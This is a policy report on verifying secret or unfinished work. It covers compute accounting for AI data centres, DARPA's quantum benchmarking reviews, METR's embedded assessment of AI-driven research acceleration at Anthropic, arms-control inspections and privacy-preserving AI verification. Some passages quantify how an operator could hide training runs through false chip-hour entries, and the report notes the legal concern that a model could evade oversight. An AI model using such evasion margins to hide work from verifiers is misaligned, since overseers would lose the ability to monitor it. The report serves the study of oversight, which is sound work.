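A data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. The table shows what an operator could do by making false entries for a small share of them, again assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

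| Share of chip-hours with false entries | Largest hidden run | Or hidden experiments of 10^22 FLOP | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,600 | 45 |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 310 | 230 |
| 0.3% | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 93 | 767 |

The verifier samples chip-hours rather than whole projects, so it is as likely to find 310 small experiments as one large run that uses the same total compute. The number of checks stays the same however many experiments the developer runs.

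Each check is harder, however, because 230 random chip-hours of research might come from nearly as many different programs, whereas segments of one large run share the same code and much of the same setup. The verifier would need the code and data for each program, and a developer could object that this exposes its whole research plan.

Kimpson's detector would also work poorly, because it needs a recording of every kind of permitted work, and researchers keep trying things that nobody has recorded. Idle time between experiments makes it harder to rule out hidden work with a power meter. A cheat would have the most spare capacity for hidden work in a data centre that uses 42 per cent of its capacity, and none in one that is fully occupied with declared work.

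| | Checking only large runs | Accounting for all compute |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer declares | Runs above a threshold | Every use of the chips |
| What the verifier looks for | Many chips working together for a long time | Chip-hours that do not match the register |
| What it can miss | Experiments, and large runs split into small parts | Work that fits within the margin of error |
| Intrusion | Limited to a few projects | Extends to all research |
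| Closest to being ready | Inspections and limits on links between chips | None of the technical methods at full scale |

A government could begin by checking large runs and asking for the total compute used on everything else, without details of each experiment. The total would show whether a developer was doing far more research than before, and the verifier could compare it with the number of chips and the electricity used. The verifier would have to see the results to judge whether the research had worked, because a thousand failed experiments can take as many chip-hours as a thousand successful ones.

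## Reviewing unfinished work with the developer's cooperation

To judge whether research has worked, reviewers need access to the developer's designs, test results and staff. Quantum computing companies are letting a US military agency examine designs for machines they have not yet built, and Anthropic and OpenAI are letting outside researchers examine unreleased AI models and the research behind them. These reviewers learn far more than they could from satellite images or power readings, but they need the developer's consent and can publish only part of what they learn.

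### A quantum computer worth more than it costs

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits make frequent errors, so most designs for a useful machine are fault-tolerant, meaning they correct errors as they run. This takes many extra qubits.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in mid-2024 to find out whether any quantum computer design could produce a "utility-scale" machine by 2033, meaning one whose calculations are worth more in dollars than it costs. DARPA reviews each company in three stages.

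| Stage | Expected length | Maximum award | What the company supplies | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | A concept for the whole machine | Whether the concept is plausible |
| B | 12 months | $15 million | A research plan, with its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | Whether the plan could deliver the machine in time |
| C | About 36 months, varying by company | $300 million | A final design, components and prototypes | Whether the company can build the machine as designed and run it as intended |

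In Stage A, the company presents a draft design at a review in the fourth month. The reviewers then tell the company how they understand the machine, which should expose gaps that a polished report could hide. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out payments of up to $150,000 after the first meeting, $500,000 after the review and $350,000 for the final report.

The reviewers grade the company's concept on 50 criteria, from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds" (Stoutimore, 2025, *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*). The criteria cover the machine's components and the connections between them, how the machine would work, and the company's processes, including its supply chain. Many grades reflect how complete a design is for its stage, so a thoroughly documented machine could score well and still be impossible to build. Separate teams of physicists therefore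 examine the doubtful points in depth, and a third group estimates what the machine's calculations would be worth.

Stage B examines the plan for building the machine. Up to $5 million pays for tasks that every company performs, and up to $10 million more pays for preparing the Stage C experiments. In Stage C, reviewers test hardware. PsiQuantum, an American company that builds qubits from light, signed a $125 million Stage C agreement in July 2026. Its press release, which The Quantum Insider published as *PsiQuantum Signs $125 Million Agreement with DARPA*, describes visits by dozens of experts during 2025, live demonstrations, and tests of manufacturing processes at the company's own site. The reviewers also checked the company's estimates of the resources useful algorithms would need.

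Few outsiders could do this work. By July 2025 the review team had more than 293 experts from 11 organisations besides DARPA, equivalent to 137.5 full-time staff. DatacenterDynamics reported that Joe Altepeter, who led the programme when it began, promised that the tests would not slow the companies down. The review is voluntary, so a company racing its rivals would have reason to leave if it took too much time.

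### Who had reached which stage

DARPA listed 15 active companies on 8 October 2026.

| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| A | Google Quantum AI, Quandela |
| B | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

A company's stage is a poor measure of how far ahead its technology is, because companies entered at different times. Microsoft and PsiQuantum entered through an earlier pilot programme, Google joined only in September 2025, and DARPA reopened Stage A in March 2026 to attract designs it had not yet seen. The list also omits any company that has finished one stage and has no contract for the next.

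A company's disappearance from the list is just as ambiguous. Stoutimore named 16 companies in Stage A in July 2025. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) listed 11 of them that November, but other participants had bought at least two of the missing five. All 11 were still active in October 2026, four of them in Stage C. Either Stage A removed the weak designs or Stage B has yet to remove any, and DARPA does not publish the grades that would show which.

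The programme has already considered designs that most specialists would have dismissed. According to Stoutimore, the conventional wisdom was that neither Microsoft nor PsiQuantum had a serious chance. Bush and Conant made a similar judgement about thermal diffusion in 1942, and the Manhattan Project had to reverse it two years later.

### Why one success is more likely than fifteen

DARPA estimates that at least one company will more likely than not build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. Its reason is that the obstacles differ between technologies and between companies, so a failure at one need not mean failure at the others. If n companies each have an independent chance p of succeeding:

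chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 15 companies, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50 per cent once each has a 4.5 per cent chance. With only the six in Stage C, each would need about an 11 per cent chance. DARPA's estimate is therefore compatible with believing that any given company will probably fail.

The assumption that the companies will succeed or fail independently is less secure than the arithmetic, because they all need customers with problems that a quantum computer can solve more cheaply than an ordinary one. DARPA concedes in its 2026 solicitation that, for most suggested uses, nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best conventional methods. If some shared obstacle had a 30 per cent chance of defeating every company, the 50 per cent would fall to 35.

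According to the same solicitation, many scientists and engineers think a useful machine based on conventional designs is still decades away. DARPA has seen confidential designs that most of those scientists have not, so its estimate deserves to be taken seriously. But it also runs a programme that becomes more important as the chance of success rises, which may influence its estimate too. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor affected the estimate without seeing the evidence, much of which will remain confidential.

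### What readiness levels leave out

Governments more often judge unfinished technology by its technology readiness level. NASA devised the scale in the 1970s and later extended it to nine levels. At level 1 scientists have observed the basic principle, at level 4 a component works in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use. American law generally requires the technology in a major weapons programme to have reached about level 6 before full development begins.

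The scale records what engineers have already demonstrated, not how hard the remaining steps are. Two components can both be at level 4 even if one needs only a larger production line and the other needs an error rate that nobody knows how to reach. In early 1944, Los Alamos would have rated the gun design well above implosion because artillery was an old technology, but only implosion could work with plutonium from a reactor.

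The levels also don't measure how much work remains. The step from 3 to 4 may take a month and the step from 6 to 7 ten years, so reaching level 6 of 9 doesn't mean a programme is two-thirds finished, and averaging the levels of its components is meaningless. Mature components can also fail when engineers connect them. John Mankins, who wrote NASA's standard definitions of the levels, proposed a companion scale in 1998 that rates the difficulty of the remaining research, up to cases that need a fundamental breakthrough. Ratings on that scale depend much more on the assessor's opinion, because there is no demonstration to base them on.

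DARPA's reviewers work backwards from the finished machine and ask what still has to be done to build it. They deliberately do not track small improvements to existing hardware. A company with an impressive prototype can therefore do badly if its design cannot be scaled up, and one with a modest prototype can advance if it has a credible plan for each risk. The drawback is that the reviewers' judgement depends on forecasts that nobody can check until nearer 2033.

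### What METR found inside Anthropic

An AI company's unreleased work is harder to review against a plan, because the company has no agreed final machine from which to work backwards. Final training runs use a small share of its research compute, and much of what the rest produces is knowledge or models for internal use. Reviewers have instead tried to measure how fast the work is progressing.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in California, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's report at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about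 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

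Outsiders testing only released models would have found less acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times given in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes new models that the company had not released. thezvi adds that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of the internal models, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

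The index can also miss progress in the models that matter most for research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described Model 2, which the company kept for internal use, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the index, about a month's progress. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes a large jump on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and guesses that the company had not trained the model in the broad range of skills the index measures.

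METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. The researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and seldom made important contributions alone.

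The estimate may be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and the years used as a baseline may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if the most recent growth is faster still. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, and it had little confidence in that finding.

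### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on that information.

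Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

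His argument is reasonable for details of training methods, but a reader cannot tell whether it justifies every cut. The missing evidence might not be conclusive either. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. The public therefore has a conclusion from people who saw the evidence and an index that partly supports it, but cannot repeat the reasoning that connects them.

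### The company's own measures

Anthropic publishes its own measures, and some suggest a much larger change. Its R&D Automation Index rates each kind of research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

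The ratings come partly from Anthropic's own models, a weakness the company acknowledges. The 26 per cent figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which is not the same as its share of the progress. If those tasks are mainly routine, handing them to Claude frees researchers' time but still leaves them with the hardest decisions.

Code output has grown even faster. In its October 2026 filing for a share sale, Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A simple model shows how that could be consistent with METR's much smaller figure:

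research speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time on other work + share on coding ÷ coding speed-up)

Someone who used to spend half the day coding and now codes 45 times as fast would work only 1.96 times as fast overall, because thinking, meetings and waiting for experiments take as long as before. But if research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, that person's code output could not have more than doubled either. Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a version of this argument about earlier Anthropic figures, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A 45-fold rise in code output suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that once wouldn't have been worth the effort, and this extra code is probably less useful per line.

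Employees' impressions are the weakest measure. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had answered quickly and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in the report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's own 2025 trial gave it reason for caution, since experienced programmers using AI took 19 per cent longer over their tasks but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster.

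These measurements matter because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, so the threshold applies either way. Whether current models had already caused enough acceleration remains in dispute, and the evidence that could settle this is largely in the material Anthropic removed.

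### Assessors with a desk in the building

METR has a second arrangement with Anthropic, on different terms. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models as still closed to them. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because assessors may also work for its rivals, but says it will generally try to share such details when a risk question depends on them.

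The embedded team has stronger publication rights than those that applied to the November report. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, so readers would at least learn that the assessor objected.

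Anthropic gives other assessors less access. Those in its lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. A middle tier receives more information and can publish without permission, subject to the same sort of cuts. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, in order to protect confidential information. This restriction weakens the review somewhat, because the colleagues best placed to spot a mistake cannot see the work.

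OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. One team may notice what another misses, though narrow scopes could leave some questions that no team examines.

Both companies choose their assessors and can decline to renew the arrangement. According to Reuters reporting in CNA's article, both had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access. Private interviews are particularly useful because an employee can mention work that nobody thought to include in the data.

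### The auditor commitment and the law

An AI accord with the White House may bring outside reviewers into more companies. On 3 December 2026 officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. CNA reports that by 31 December the companies are to set up internal teams and engage outside auditors to check the safety of their models. They are also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

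The auditor will work for the company under review, as a financial auditor does. But financial auditors apply accounting standards that the client did not write, and investors can sue over a false report. AI has no equivalent standard for judging the progress of unreleased research. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own controls without assessing that progress.

The law requires little disclosure about models that stay inside a company. California's frontier AI law requires a public transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so a model like Model 2 does not need one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must still explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment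 of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are not public.

The summaries cover the dangers of models rather than progress in developing them, and a powerful internal model could fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Most duties under the EU's AI Act apply when a company places a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. Neither law requires a company to report how much AI is speeding up its research. Internal use is already extensive. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Business Today.

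### Who gains from looking advanced

The two kinds of review differ in who controls them and in what the developer hopes they will find.

| | DARPA's quantum initiative | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | DARPA pays the reviewers and part of the company's costs | Donors fund METR; Anthropic provides access and free use of its models |
| Who chooses the reviewers | DARPA | Anthropic |
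| Who sets the milestones | DARPA, with Stage C tailored to each company's plan | Nobody outside; Anthropic wrote the acceleration threshold and decides whether it has met it |
| Who may publish | The company can publish its own data; DARPA announces who advances | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Gain from looking advanced | The next award, and investors' confidence | Customers, investors and recruits |
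| Gain from looking slow | Almost none | Fewer safety obligations, less pressure from governments |

Unlike METR, DARPA has leverage over the companies because it funds them. DARPA pays companies as they reach milestones and can decline to offer the next stage. It also caps Stage C payments in any year at half of what the company spends on developing its machine, so a company receiving $100 million must be spending at least $200 million. Private investors therefore have to share the risk, although some of them may be investing because DARPA promoted the company.

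Conflict-of-interest rules bar DARPA's support contractors from developing machines for the programme, and the government cannot share confidential designs outside the review team without the company's written permission. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2025) adds that the agency does not expect to stop companies publishing their own data. The public record therefore tends to be favourable. For example, PsiQuantum, which passed DARPA's scrutiny, has given its own public account of it.

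A quantum company nearly always gains by looking advanced, so its reviewers mainly have to guard against exaggeration, and missing evidence counts against the company. An AI developer, however, can benefit from withholding evidence. If Anthropic had withheld the scores of its unreleased models, METR would have had only the lower estimate of acceleration, and the company might have looked further from its threshold.

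Anthropic shared those scores, which counts in its favour, but it had conflicting motives. It was preparing to sell shares, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports his case. METR's motives also conflict. It depends on companies for access, so it has reason not to offend them, but concern about AI's dangers could incline it towards alarming results. According to thezvi, however, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

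## Verifying without exposing secrets

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside reviewers on negotiated terms and could withhold what they thought too sensitive. A government that admits a rival's inspectors has less protection, because they may report its secrets to that rival, so it may refuse inspectors even if it is keeping its promises.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the difficulty of verifying compliance without exposing secrets to be the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons. Access that reassures one side can also reveal the other side's weaknesses. A deal is possible only if inspectors can learn enough about compliance without learning too much about everything else.

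### Two conditions for a deal

Their model has two governments. One could build a weapon in secret, and the other could respond with sanctions, an attack or an arms build-up of its own. A deal would spare both sides these costs, and part of the saving can go to the first government as a reward for not arming. In simplified form, that government will keep the deal if:

chance of losing the reward × reward ≥ chance of getting the weapon × gain from it − cost of trying

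A country that tries to build the weapon loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. Suppose the reward is worth 10, the weapon is worth 30, and an attempt costs 1. To deter an attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success, monitors need a 38 per cent chance of detecting it if it fails. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, they need a 71 per cent chance of detection. A country that could build the weapon quickly therefore has to accept closer monitoring.

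The second condition limits how close the monitoring can be. If inspectors would learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal, the other government will not let them in. When reassurance requires more access than is safe, there is no deal, although both sides would prefer one. The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a government was complying.

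The risk depends on what else inspectors would see. Verifying a ban on producing bomb material mostly requires visits to a few large plants, while verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Visits to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets, which Iran also fears now.

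### Refusals by governments with other things to hide

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors wanted to search them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

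Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman therefore reject the explanation given earlier, that Iraq kept its capabilities unclear to deter Iran. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman's argument that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war is less convincing, because Washington had been trying to remove Saddam for years and Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

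Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because they would expose its shortages. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspections would reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The powers therefore limited only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

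The INF Treaty negotiations show that narrower inspections can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The second round produced the more limited plan described earlier, which put monitors at one factory gate. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors also had a detector that could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron emissions, so they did not need to see inside the missile.

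The technology had changed, and Soviet leaders had also concluded that their officers opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. This complicates the theory, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspections would endanger security. The same history can also support different explanations. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the missile limits of the early 1970s, whereas Vaynman and Volpe later gave more weight to changes in the missiles themselves.

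### Limiting what inspectors can see

One remedy is for inspectors from a neutral body to report only whether a country is complying. Both sides must then trust the body, and Iraq's experience with UN teams shows why they might not. Governments have rarely relied on outsiders to verify agreements between two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification arrangements in such agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of them.

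Managed access lets the host control what inspectors see on a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows similar arrangements, provided inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear material and activities.

Managed access requires little special equipment. The host has to be sure that the inspectors' instruments record only what the two sides agreed, so it usually examines the instruments first. The inspectors have to accept some uncertainty about the rooms they don't enter. If they may choose five of 20 rooms and one of the 20 contains a violation, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering that room.

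Covering an object to protect its secrets does not work when inspectors need to examine the object itself. New START inspectors could count covered objects on a missile, but a treaty to dismantle warheads would require proof that each warhead was real. The radiation measurements that could prove this would also reveal the warhead's design.

### Checking a warhead without learning its design

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that American weapons laboratories developed. Inspectors first obtain a "golden copy", a warhead they have good reason to believe is real, for example by choosing a deployed missile at random. They then measure the golden copy and each warhead due for dismantling in the same way, and accept the warheads that match it.

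An information barrier keeps the measurements inside a sealed machine that reports only yes or no. The host must trust the machine not to store or transmit the design, and the inspectors must trust it not to report a false match. Neither side can easily check the machine, because an ordinary chip has millions of parts too small to see with X-ray imaging. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger.

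A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a barrier, because the measurement itself contains nothing worth stealing. It convinces someone that a statement is true and teaches them nothing else. Physicists at Princeton proposed a version for warheads in 2014:

1. The two sides agree on a final count for every neutron detector, say 1,000.
2. The host secretly preloads each detector. If the golden copy would let 300 neutrons reach a detector, the host preloads it with 700.
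3. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to put behind which warhead.
4. Neutrons pass through both warheads. If every detector then reads about 1,000, the warheads match, and the readings reveal nothing about their shape.

The random choice prevents the host from preparing special detectors for a fake. A host who tried to cheat would have at best an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than one chance in a thousand over ten rounds. In a 2016 experiment with metal cubes instead of warheads, the Princeton team could tell whether two arrangements of cubes matched without revealing either arrangement.

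Kowitt and colleagues hide the design by having the host put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the neutron beam. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the number that get through a warhead depends on what it is made of. Suppose the source emits 10,000 neutrons of one energy, the foil lets half through, and the golden copy lets through 40 per cent of those. The detector counts 2,000, but a thinner foil that passed 80 per cent and a warhead that passed 25 per cent would give the same number. A fake that passed 60 per cent would give 3,000 with the original foil and fail the test. The inspectors must therefore make sure nobody changes the foil between measurements.

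Faster neutrons reach the detector first, so their arrival time shows their energy. The team built a counter that records neutrons only in agreed time windows. It has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each around a centimetre across, and no digital chips. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Plates of highly enriched uranium stood in for the golden copy and plates of depleted uranium for a fake. Using counts from just two time windows, the device gave matching results for the enriched plates and a different result for the depleted ones.

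A working system would have to catch much subtler fakes than depleted uranium. More time windows would help, but each one would also reveal more. The team did not explain how to certify the parts or check the detector, cables and neutron source. Someone could still substitute a doctored part before delivery.

| Method | What the host must trust | What the inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | The inspectors' instruments, and their discretion | That the areas they cannot see contain no violation |
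| Digital information barrier | That the machine leaks nothing | That the machine reports the true result |
| Preloaded detectors | That nobody can read the preloaded counts | The golden copy, the detectors and the random choice |
| Foil and analog counter | The foil, and the 15 parts that carry the raw signal | The golden copy, the whole counter, and that the foil stays in place |

### Checking AI without copying it

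Leaks are more damaging in AI because a model is a computer file that a thief can copy in full. Many of the secrets also belong to companies, which can obstruct a treaty too. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Anthropic's cuts to METR's report reflect a similar conflict between evidence and secrecy.

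One option is to check the work in a facility that both sides control, such as the neutral data centre described earlier. Computers there confirm that the developer's code and data match the fingerprints recorded during the original work, test whether the work obeyed the rules, and release only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taking such fingerprints of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre.

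Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets as well. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. He also thinks software can protect secrets better than a human inspector can, because both sides can examine every line and confirm that it keeps only what it needs.

Both sides still have to trust the computers in the shared facility. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that the two sides can guard together. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a system meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. The system would repeat calculations, cross-check the results and physically monitor the equipment until zero-knowledge proofs become practical for work on this scale.

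The verifier could instead receive a signed statement, or attestation, of only whether the developer complied. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor examines private material inside a protected part of a computer and signs its findings without releasing the material. The developer must trust the hardware not to leak the material, and the verifier must trust it to run the agreed auditor. The verifier must also trust the auditor's judgement, since a weak model could miss a violation.

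Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier can ask enough questions. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find an exact number between 1 and 1,024, such as how many servers a project uses. *Agentic Witnessing* therefore limits the number of questions and how much information the answers can reveal.

Some checks are hard to make both quick and private. Calculation can show whether a training run exceeded a FLOP limit, but determining whether a model is dangerous may require an expert's opinion or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers checks that depend on such outside judgements or measurements, and cites earlier research that established limits on how quick these checks can be, even without privacy.

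Less intrusive methods can also leave large gaps. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings do little to rule out hidden computing unless the verifier can also take other steps, such as rerunning the declared work. To rerun it, the verifier would need the developer's code and data, or a shared facility that could protect them.

### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size:

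1. Each side fears espionage, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other side is less sure of compliance.
3. Better analysis reduces the doubt, but also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the inspected side wants to restrict them further.
4. Opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage.

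Even reports that contain only totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. An analyst could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Data that seem harmless now may reveal more in a few years, when the other side has better software.

Daley proposes that the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, a requirement he calls "filterability". Before an agreement takes effect, experts would test how much each monitoring system reveals beyond compliance, including when someone asks repeated questions or adds data from elsewhere. The agreement would also limit how long monitors could keep the data.

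Parts of this already exist on a small scale. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that makes an AI service declare what it discloses, so that it cannot conceal a disclosure without being detected. In a test with AI agents, the declarations increased the time per task by only 0.44 per cent. That system protects customers' data from the companies that run AI services, which is a much easier problem than protecting a government's secrets from another government.

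Daley's feedback loop is an argument about incentives, and he does not measure its strength. Better technology had the opposite effect in the INF negotiations, where a narrow sensor made inspections easier to accept. The difference may lie in how much information a monitor keeps. As software improves, it could extract more from a year of detailed power readings, but it cannot recover what the analog counter discarded before recording. This favours systems that discard information at the start over those that collect everything and depend on their operators' promise to protect it.

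Harack thinks the United States and China could verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets, and Daley accepts that a well-designed zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal. But the protocol's mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions, including that the hardware works as described. A government might learn from other sources what the protocol conceals. It might also break the hardware, so Harack wants stronger protection for state secrets than today's confidential computing provides.

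Daley calls it a conjecture that monitoring of frontier compute could be made filterable against a state. He wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to start joint tests of what candidate systems detect and leak before negotiating positions harden. His precedent is the group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a nuclear test ban.

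## Deciding what the evidence shows and when to act

Monitoring rarely produces proof. An analyst usually has a few indicators, some searches that found nothing, and an earlier opinion about how likely the programme was. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to calculate how much each piece of evidence should change that opinion. How to respond also depends on which mistakes a government is more willing to risk.

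### One indicator and one empty search

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme. She then sees an indicator that appears in 80 per cent of countries with such a programme and in 5 per cent of countries without one. Out of 1,000 countries like this, 100 would have a programme and 80 of those would show the indicator. Of the 900 innocent countries, 45 would show it too. The chance that a country showing it has a programme is therefore:

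80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

Now suppose that she has no indicator and orders a search instead. The search would find a real programme 70 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the country is either one of the 30 whose programme the search would miss or one of the 900 innocent ones:

30 ÷ (30 + 900) ≈ 3%

To combine evidence, it is easier to work in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a programme ÷ chance if there is not)

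The indicator multiplies the odds by 16 (80 ÷ 5), and the empty search multiplies them by 0.3. If the analyst has both, odds of 1 to 9 become 4.8 to 9, a probability of 35 per cent.

| Probability beforehand | After the indicator | After the empty search | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10% | 64% | 3% | 35% |
| 30% | 87% | 11% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% | 23% | 83% |

Two analysts can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree, because they began with different opinions.

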